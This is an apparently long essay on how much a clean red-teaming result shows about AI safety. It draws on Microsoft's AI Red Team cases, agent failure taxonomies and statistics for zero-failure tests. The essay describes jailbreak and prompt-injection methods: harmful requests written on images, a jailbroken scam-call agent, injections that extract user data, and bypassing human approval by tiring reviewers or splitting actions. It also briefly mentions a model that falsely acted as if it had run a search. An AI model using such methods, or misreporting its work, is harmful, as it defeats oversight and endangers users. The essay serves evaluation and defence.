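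The proof depends on several assumptions. The weight α must be above zero, which rules out very little because language models normally give almost any text at least a tiny probability. The more demanding assumptions are that the bad component's text remains distinguishable from the good component's by some minimum amount on average, however long the prompt becomes, and that the bad component keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt contains. Real models may not meet these conditions for every behaviour that developers worry about.

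Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and finding it may be very difficult. The attacker in the example needs sentences with a ratio of ten. If the best available sentences had a ratio of 1.01, the attacker would need about 1,400 of them to reach even odds.

The theorem also covers only the model itself. Many products have separate filters, which might block a long, strange prompt before it reaches the model or a harmful answer before it reaches the user. An attacker would then need a prompt that makes the model misbehave and also gets past the filters, and the theorem does not prove that one exists. It is a good reason to doubt any claim that no prompt can make a model misbehave, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how long it would take to break a particular product.

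### Software has unknown kinds of flaw too

The comparison so far may have overstated how reliably testers can divide up the inputs of conventional software. David C recounts that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010, and that the flaw is now rare on websites. Before those first descriptions, a careful tester could have read every line of a vulnerable website's code and still passed it. The program handled all surnames alike, so the tester would have put Smith and O'Brien in the same class. But the database treated them differently, because an apostrophe can mark the end of a piece of text in SQL.

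Reading code therefore produces good classes of inputs only if the tester knows which differences between them matter. Penetration testers have never been able to rule out kinds of flaw that nobody had thought of, and their clean results share this weakness with those of AI red teams.

The two fields differ more in what happens after somebody discovers a new kind of flaw. Once programmers understood SQL injection, they could list the places it might occur and repair each one. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and three years later David C knew of no equivalent repair. Three years is not long, since SQL injection attacks were still increasing a decade after they were first described. A stronger reason for pessimism is that current models process instructions and data together as text, though a future design might separate them.

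### Could interpretability supply the classes?

Interpretability researchers study how the internal parts of a network produce its behaviour, and they may one day find the classes that testers lack. Much of this work concerns neurons, small units that each calculate a number from the signals they receive. A neuron "fires" when that number is far from zero. If researchers knew what every neuron did, testers might be able to group prompts by the neurons that fire, much as they group a program's inputs by the lines of code that run. For example, if an English request and its Welsh translation both made the neurons that lead to a refusal fire, testers could try just one of the two. If a disguised version of the request did not make those neurons fire, testers would know to look there for a failure.

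For years this seemed hopeless, because many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most such mixtures make sense on closer study, and concluded that this neuron detects V-shapes. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how strongly a neuron must fire for the response to count, and on what counts as one job.

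Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what makes it fire, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of one type of neuron activation in a model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. If few neurons matter for any given prompt, a tester has less to keep track of.

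Even when a neuron has one clear job, the inputs that activate it may not be equally safe. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" whether the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. A tester who grouped prompts by this neuron alone would put a question about hacking with one about the Bible. Whether an answer is harmful depends on many neurons together. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that a neuron that seems harmless alone could be part of something dangerous when combined with another. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion possible pairs.

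Attackers also choose unusual inputs. Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons and used them to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that made a neuron fire from random text. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but it also means that deliberately written text can push a neuron beyond the range researchers have observed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings hold for jailbreaks and nonsense text, which a red team would most need to know.

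Interpretability can help testers even before it can divide a model's inputs into complete classes. In work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap found that examining neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. An auditor who examines a model's internals as well as its answers may be more likely to find an existing failure, and a clean result would then be stronger evidence that the model has no such failure.

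## What Microsoft's AI Red Team found in more than 100 products

Testers who can't divide a model's inputs into classes have to rely more on experience of how similar products failed. Microsoft's AI Red Team has been gathering it since 2018 and has published part of it. The team found both ordinary software flaws and language model failures, so its cases allow a fairly direct comparison of what a clean result means when testing for each.

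### From software flaws to harmful content

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the team grew out of earlier red-teaming work at Microsoft. At first it mostly looked for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning systems, and in 2021 it still focused mainly on application security. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023, followed by more of the AI assistants that Microsoft calls copilots. These products connected a language model to databases, outside documents and other software, and some could act on a user's behalf. They could also produce hate speech or material about self-harm, so the team increasingly tested for harmful content while continuing to look for ways to steal data or run unauthorised code.

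By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the mix as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. About three-quarters were therefore software built around a model, and a clean result for a model is a poor guide to the products that contain it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack that works on a bare model may not work on a finished product, and that testers who ignore the filters, databases and other ordinary software will miss weaknesses an attacker could use.

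Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports that the red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These figures don't give the exact share that the red team tested, because the two periods only partly overlap and one operation can cover several products. But most releases probably never went to the team, which concentrates on new and high-impact technology. A customer who hears that a feature passed its release review shouldn't assume that the red team tried to break it and failed.

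Tori Westerhoff, a director of the team, compares it to an "indicator light" in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, and says that it is not "the full workup". The team looks for examples of failure before release, while other groups measure risks more systematically. When the team finds no examples, it has therefore not measured how often the product fails.

### How the team describes an attack

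Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack under five headings. The *system* is the product under test. The *actor* is the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user. The *techniques* are what the actor does, including the stages of the attack and the steps needed to reproduce it. The *weakness* is what made the attack possible, and the *impact* is the resulting harm. Where they can, the testers match techniques to entries in two public MITRE catalogues, ATT&CK for attacks on conventional systems and ATLAS for attacks on AI.

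The testers start planning by asking what the product can do and where people will use it. They then choose the harms that worry them most and work backwards to ways an attacker might cause them. A model needs more attention when it summarises patient records than when it is used in a creative writing tool.

The testers also skip attacks that a model isn't capable enough to understand. Some small models can't read base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, so sending them harmful requests in base64 would be pointless. But a product that is safe because its model can't understand an attack may become unsafe when the developer switches to a more capable model. The team also noticed that the larger models in Phi-3, a family of Microsoft language models, generally followed instructions better, which may have made them easier to jailbreak.

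A clean report could fill in four of the five headings by listing the system, the actors imitated, the techniques tried and the impacts sought, but the fifth, the weakness, is harder to fill in. A penetration tester can write that a site has no SQL injection because that weakness is defined before the test begins. With a model, testers may be able to name the weakness only after an attack has worked, and even then they may learn little from the name.

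### A video file and a picture of some text

Two of the team's cases had similar attackers but very different weaknesses.

| | Video-processing service | Vision language model |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Malicious user | Malicious user |
| Technique | Upload a specially made video | Write a harmful request on an image |
| Weakness | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | Insufficient safety training |
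| Impact | Possible access to internal resources | Content that could help with illegal acts |
| Repair | Update the video software and isolate it | Not reported |

The video service used generative AI, but its flaw was in an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. The flaw allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly, such as a company's internal network. An attacker could do this by uploading a malicious video, and might then have gained extra privileges. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

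The two repairs support different claims. The update removed a known flaw, and a tester can confirm this by checking which version is running. The isolation also protects the service against similar flaws in FFmpeg that nobody has found yet. If testers confirm that the isolated program can't contact the internal network, they can rule out this route for every possible video without trying many of them, just as the testers of the imaginary shop didn't need to try every surname.

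A vision language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. The team tried a variety of techniques on one such model, which usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote malicious instructions on an image. In an example SC Media describes, the model gave advice on identity theft that it would otherwise have refused to give.

Testers who had used only typed text could have truthfully reported that the model usually refused, but they would have learned almost nothing about its vulnerability to images. If the model is about equally likely to refuse typed text whether or not it is vulnerable to images, the likelihood ratio is about 1.

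The names of the weaknesses also differ in how much they help the next tester. Someone who reads "CWE-918" knows to check every place where a server fetches something at a user's request. But "insufficient safety training" means little more than that the training didn't work, and doesn't identify other inputs it might have failed to cover. If developers trained the model to refuse requests written on images, testers would still have to try handwriting, diagrams or several images in a row.

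Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give success rates for this case, but Broomfield and colleagues' figures show how much those rates can differ between typed text and pictures.

### Sometimes safety training carries over

A model's safeguards sometimes hold when the form of a request changes. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models for harmful content in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Developers had done the later stage of training, which includes safety training, only in English, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. For these models, a clean result in English would have been a reasonable guide to results in Dutch.

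A clean result in English would be a less reliable guide to languages with much less written material for models to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that these languages need further study, and that testers must also consider what counts as harmful in different cultures. A translated set of English prompts would probably miss a local slur or a false rumour about a local election, even if the translation were perfect.

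Neither the image case nor the Phi-3.5 case supports a general rule, so testers have to check whether a result in one form carries over to another. They can do this with fairly little effort by taking a sample of requests that the model refused in one form and sending them in the other. Including this comparison in a report gives readers some evidence of whether its findings extend to the other form.

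While Microsoft was training Phi-3, its red team repeatedly attacked the models, and developers worked on the failures found in each round. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle and recommend continuing until a system resists a wide range of attacks. The cycle is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes the final clean result harder to interpret.

Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and the team's methods can reveal six of them. After enough rounds, the developers have repaired all six and the team finds nothing. The team would also have found nothing if the other four weaknesses did not exist, so for those four the likelihood ratio is 1. The repairs may have made some of the four less serious, but the last round can't show that, though a new team with different methods might. Repairs can also introduce new risks, so Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds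 of attack and defence over a single round of testing. The result applies only to the version of the model that the team tested, and other Microsoft researchers have found that further training can undo a model's safeguards.

### What PyRIT automates

The team distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, which makes models easy to compare but can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Red-teaming takes more human effort but can reveal new harms.

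In one case, the testers tested whether a leading language model could run telephone-style scams. They used a jailbreak to get the model to accept the task and gave it information about methods of persuasion. They then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. This showed that the system could be built, but did not measure how many people would fall for it. A benchmark of single written questions would have missed the risk, because the danger came from combining the model with other tools.

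Red-teaming by hand became impractical as the number of products grew, so the team built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, and released it as open source. A tester starts with a goal and a set of prompts. PyRIT can convert the prompts into other forms, such as a different encoding, and send them to the target. For attacks that take several messages, it can use another language model to read each reply and write the next message. It can also score the answers automatically. The testers still decide what to look for and which methods to use.

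If a tester has 200 harmful requests, puts each into ten forms and sends each form five times, PyRIT makes 10,000 attempts. That is much better than having a person try each request once, especially because a model's answers vary. But the attempts still cover only 200 requests in ten forms, and the same scorer may judge all the answers. If the scorer doesn't flag a dangerous answer about chemistry, it may well miss the same answer each time. More attempts also can't reveal a weakness to images if all ten forms are text.

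Microsoft reports that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of language models as judges, which can make conclusions about a system's safety unreliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues want people to stay involved partly because judging an answer may take expert knowledge, familiarity with a culture or an understanding of how a distressed user would feel.

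People also plan attacks that combine several parts of a product. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then wrote prompt injections by hand to make the model generate a program that ran those functions and extracted private user data. If they had tested each part separately, they might have considered the leaked names a minor problem and never found a way to reach the data.

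Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, which calculate how small changes to an input would affect a model's output and use this to search for an input that produces the output the attacker wants. These attacks take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model. The team found that simple methods often work as well or better. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by other researchers of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector, where the attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. The team recommends starting with simple attacks because real attackers are more likely to try them. A clean result against gradient-based attacks is therefore no substitute for testing with simple ones.

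In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a tool built on PyRIT for engineers who are developing AI agents. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) explains that PyRIT is mainly for researchers who look for weaknesses after a system is built. Microsoft describes RAMPART's tests as repeatable, so engineers can run them regularly to check whether a system still meets a stated safety claim. A pass is useful evidence that an old failure hasn't returned, but little evidence about attacks nobody has added to the tests.

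### One year later, seven more kinds of failure

The team also publishes lists of ways that AI systems can fail, including version 1.0 of a taxonomy for AI agents, released in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team compiled it by cataloguing failures from its own tests of agents, asking other groups at Microsoft to check and refine the list, and interviewing outside developers.

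The taxonomy separates security failures, such as an attacker changing what an agent is trying to do, from safety failures, such as an agent giving some users worse service. It also separates failures that are new to agents from older ones that agents make more likely or more serious. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) counts at least ten broad classes of new failures.

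Some of the failure modes on the list were predictions. According to the abstract of Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the analysis covered "current and envisaged future" systems. In June 2026, after a year of testing agents already in use, the team published version 2.0. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* names seven new categories.

| New category | What goes wrong |
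|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside tool or template contains instructions that change what the agent does |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and nothing checks the claim |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent |
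| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a long session influences later steps |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the standard connections between agents and tools |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals details of its tools, instructions or approval rules that help an attacker |

Some of these categories reflect changes in technology. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen had moved from research into ordinary use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software became public in 2025. Other categories correct the first version. For example, it covered compromised agents but did not clearly distinguish an attacker who takes over an agent from one who only redirects its goal.

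A company that tested an agent against version 1.0 in May 2025 and found nothing can still use the result. If the agent can't see a screen, the category for visual attacks doesn't apply. A thorough tester may also have tried goal hijacking as a form of agent compromise. But if the agent did use a screen and nobody tested what it would do with hidden text, the clean result was never evidence about that failure, even before the new category was added.

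Such a gap can matter more than the quality of the original test. Suppose the agent had a 50% chance of having a serious flaw from the old list and, independently, a 30% chance of having one found only on the new list. The overall chance of at least one serious flaw would be 65%. If a test with a 90% chance of detecting an old-list flaw came back clean, the chance of such a flaw would fall to about 9%, and the overall chance to about 36%. A clean result from a perfect test of the old list would still leave the overall chance at 30%, so the company would now gain far more from testing the new categories than from repeating the old test more carefully.

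Microsoft wants red teams to treat all seven categories as mandatory. It warns that tests of the model alone will not reveal several important failures, and the year's findings suggest why. The failure its testers exploited most consistently was the bypass of human approval, which requires a person to agree before the agent does something important. Sometimes the testers wore reviewers down with requests until the reviewers stopped paying attention. At other times they divided a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed review, so a tester who examined each step separately could have passed them all.

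The year's findings also showed that some of the predictions behind version 1.0 were wrong, though Microsoft doesn't specify which. A red team spends part of its time on failures it expects, so knowing which predictions were wrong would help readers judge how well it chooses what to test. The team failed to foresee some failures and wrongly predicted others, and readers can reasonably expect version 2.0 to have both faults. Microsoft says it will keep updating the list.

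### Help from outside

In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) acknowledges that finding many of the most serious failures requires specialist knowledge, languages or regional understanding that no single internal team can fully supply.

In the first part of the alliance, Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents to do their own research on AI safety and security, without requiring particular results. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports a gift of $25,000 to the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. In the second part, Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can join its red-teaming directly.

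The gifts may lead to better methods, but they don't strengthen any existing clean result, because the laboratories don't have to test Microsoft's products. The network of specialists could help sooner. When Lin and colleagues had ten testers examine a university network, most of the flaws were found by only one or two of them. The findings of people with different languages and training might overlap even less.

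Outside teams could also help Microsoft estimate how many flaws its own team misses. Suppose the internal team finds ten flaws in a product and an independent team finds eight, four of which are the same. The outside team found four of the internal team's ten, or 40%. If its eight findings are also 40% of all the flaws, the product has 20. Together the teams found 14, so about six remain. This calculation assumes that flaws that are hard for one team to find aren't also hard for the other. That is usually too optimistic, so the true number would probably be higher. The calculation also doesn't work if neither team finds anything.

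Over the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. A published comparison of their findings with the internal team's would be valuable.

### What the published cases can support

Microsoft chooses which findings to publish. It does not say how many operations found nothing, or estimate how often its testers find a flaw that is present. This matters much more for some conclusions than for others.

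One real example is enough to show that something can happen, even if the team picked it for its paper. The image case shows that a model can refuse typed requests and still comply when they are written on an image. That case can't show how many models have the problem, and neither can the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, because they aren't a representative sample. The 100 products aren't a random sample of AI products either, since Microsoft made or used them and had reasons to send them to the team.

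Bryan, a leader of the team, reports in the slides for a 2024 talk, *AIRT Wrapped*, that it tested about 100 systems in the previous year and had "100s of findings". If there were 300 findings, the team might have found three flaws in every system, or ten flaws in each of 30 systems and none in the other 70. In the first case, a clean result would be so unusual that it would suggest the product was much better than most. In the second, clean results would be normal, and readers would need to know whether the 70 systems were safe or just hard to test.

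Microsoft could learn more than it has published about what a clean result shows. Its engineers could plant flaws in some products without telling the testers which ones, and it could then report how many of the flaws the testers found. It could also count the serious flaws that other people later discovered in products that passed. Its security response centre handled more than 11,000 reports in 2025, though these presumably covered far more than AI. Counting later discoveries would favour products that few people attack, since their flaws might never be found.

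Until such figures exist, the team's record is better evidence about how to test than about how safe Microsoft's products are. It gives testers good reasons to try images as well as text, to attack whole products, and to update their lists. A customer with a clean report from the team still has to guess how likely the team was to find a failure.

### Will prompt injection go the way of buffer overflows?

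Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They cite the theorem by Wolf and colleagues about prompts that can trigger rare behaviour, and argue that the practical aim should be to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They nevertheless expect prompt injection to become manageable, as buffer overflows did. Buffer overflows were a major problem in the early 2000s, and developers have since largely brought them under control, though not eliminated them, through several layers of defence and safer design.

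A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than fits in the memory it has reserved, as in the libwebp flaw that Google's fuzzing missed. Programmers can prevent one by checking the size of the data before writing it. Some programming languages do this automatically, and operating systems have added protections that make the remaining overflows harder to exploit. If prompt injection came to have similar standard defences, a clean result would be more convincing, because testers could check that those defences were in place as well as trying attacks.

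Microsoft has made some progress towards layers of defence. It has improved its filters for detecting injected instructions and uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks outside text to help a model distinguish it from trusted instructions. It also restricts what models can access, so an injection that gets through does less damage.

The team's own test results are less encouraging. In June 2026, about a year and a half after the forecast, instructions hidden in outside content were still its testers' most reliable way into an agent. Some of these attacks led to serious harm, such as data theft, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent. One successful injection could also place instructions in an agent's long-term memory and affect later sessions.

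This doesn't refute the forecast, which had no date. Buffer overflows took many years to bring under control. "Most reliable" is also only a ranking, so injections could have become much harder and still be the easiest way in. Success rates from the same kind of test in 2025 and 2026 would help settle the matter, but Microsoft hasn't published any.

The comparison has a weakness, because a program can always check exactly whether data fits in a piece of memory, but there is no equally exact test for whether a sentence in an email will act as an instruction to a language model. For much the same reason, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

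The forecast is more plausible for the damage that injections cause than for the injections themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output. A developer who does this will use ordinary software to limit what the model can reach, and testers can check those limits thoroughly. Prompt injection could then become a much smaller problem even if attackers can still make the model misbehave.

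## How many clean trials support how strong a claim

If a tool such as PyRIT sends a model 10,000 harmful requests and gets 10,000 refusals, testers can calculate how high the model's failure rate might still be. Surgeons use the same calculation for complications that none of their patients has had yet. The calculation needs only the number of trials, but it assumes that they are independent and resemble real use. Red-teaming often breaks both assumptions.

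### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same chance *p* of producing a failure, and that the result of one trial doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single trial passes is 1 − *p*, the chance that two pass is (1 − *p*)², and so on:

chance of no failures in *n* trials = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

AdvBench is a widely used collection of 520 harmful test prompts. A model that fails 1 prompt in 100 would pass all 520 about 0.5% of the time. A model that fails 1 in 1,000 would pass them all 59% of the time, and one that fails 1 in 10,000 would pass them all 95% of the time.

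To set an upper limit on the failure rate, testers look for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is simply:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for groups of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients with no adverse events, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

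For 520 clean prompts, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 failures. For 10,000 clean prompts, the limit is 0.03%, or about 300 failures in a million requests.

The figure of 5,700 is a pessimistic limit, not a forecast. If the true rate were higher than 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being lower, because that chance also depends on what the testers believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these upper limits can lead to poor results when people use them in further predictions or decisions, and that starting beliefs meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting recommendations. For example, someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would expect about 1,900 failures in a million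 after 520 clean prompts. Another standard "neutral" starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 960.

### How far a clean run should shift belief

An upper limit doesn't tell a buyer how much more likely the model now is to be safe. Kaur answers this by comparing an unsafe model that fails at rate *p* with an acceptable one that fails half as often, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then:

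[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

If an unsafe model fails 1 prompt in 100 and a safe model fails half as often, the unsafe model is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or 0.07, times as likely as the safe one to pass all 520 prompts. After a clean result, someone who started from even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 7%. If the unsafe model fails only 1 prompt in 1,000 and the safe model still fails half as often, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%.

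Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean prompts are necessary for a given change in the odds.

| What the clean run should achieve | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of "unsafe" | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave the unsafe model under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
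| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, needs the last row. That row requires 915 prompts for a common harm, which is feasible, but almost a million for a harm that occurs 1 time in 100,000.

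The figures in the table follow from the formula, but Kaur overstates one result in saying that current public benchmarks support every claim in the first column. The largest benchmark in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for all of them, but AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the first three rows and not for the hundredfold change.

Seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit are large enough that a model failing on 1 in 100 prompts would have less than a 5% chance of passing. None is large enough to do the same for a model failing on 1 in 1,000, which would pass the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time and the largest suite 12% of the time. Comparing two models takes more data. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, and with AdvBench, they have a 23% chance.

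Kaur assumed these failure rates, based partly on published estimates, and applied the same rates to every suite. The audit therefore shows what a given number of prompts could reveal, not how often any model fails. The suites also don't all measure the same thing, since one contains multiple-choice questions and another has 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much.

The choice of "half as often" has a limited effect. If an acceptable model never failed, a tenfold change at a failure rate of 1 in 100 would take 230 clean prompts instead of 458. Halving the numbers in the last column would still leave most of them impractically large.

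Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical maximum. A clean run of that size halves the odds only if the unsafe model fails more often than about 1 time in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. But Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because a few hundred prompts can support a substantial claim about a harm that an unsafe model would produce 1% of the time. Nobody has good estimates of whether an unsafe model would produce the most dangerous harms, such as help with biological weapons, more or less often than about 1 time in 72,000.

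### One failure compared with none

It may seem obvious that a single failure outweighs a clean run, but this depends on how often an unsafe model would fail. Suppose that exactly one prompt in *n* produces harmful output. That failure is twice as likely from the unsafe model, but the other *n* − 1 prompts still count in the model's favour:

likelihood ratio = 2 × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

The table applies this to 520 prompts, starting from even odds.

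| Unsafe model's failure rate | Failures expected from it | Chance of "unsafe" after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 2.6 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.052 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0052 | 50% | 67% |

Kaur calculates that the two results carry equal weight when the unsafe model's rate is about ln 2/*n*, or 1 in 750 for 520 prompts. At higher rates, the clean run is stronger evidence. Kaur calculates that at 1 in 100 it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, on a logarithmic scale.

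This is correct but easy to misread. At that rate, a clean run and a single failure are both evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would have failed about five times in 520 trials. A single failure counts against the model only if an unsafe model's failure rate is below about 1 in 375. For very rare harms, a clean run barely changes the odds that the model is unsafe, but one failure nearly doubles them.

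### Prompts from the same template

People who write benchmarks often make many prompts from one template by changing a few words. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra prompt adds less information than a new idea would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, which ranges from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. The effective number of trials is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect.

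If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, the design effect would be 3.4 and the prompts would count as about 153 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. With a correlation of 1, the prompts would count as only 21 trials and the limit would be about 13%. Kaur warns that using an effective number of trials in the binomial formula is only a rough method, and recommends models that represent the grouping directly.

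Testers also can't measure the correlation from a clean run, because every result is the same. They would have to estimate it from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed, or assume a cautious value.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group, but they can reveal something that new prompts do not. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they took one answer with randomness switched off, then 10,000 random answers.

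| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge scored the answers, and over so many tries even a very accurate judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one for 63% of requests. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge erred less often than that, if it was about equally accurate for every model. Judge error therefore probably doesn't explain most of the increase for the first three. These models are small, however, and the figures may not apply to today's leading systems.

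Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

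### Test prompts and real conversations

Benchmark prompts also differ from what users type, as Kaur's comparison showed. One solution is to take the trials from real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used automated graders to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model after its release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

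For disallowed content, when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused misbehaviour before predicted the direction only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A set of hard prompts can be useful for finding failures and still be a poor guide to whether users will see more of them.

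The replays were worse at predicting exact rates. Overall, they did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst error was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the live product.

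Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that 95% of the rates it measured on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were within about a factor of eleven of the real rates. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one.

Even with realistic prompts, detecting rare failures takes many trials. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. By the binomial formula, a replay of a million conversations would miss it 90% of the time.

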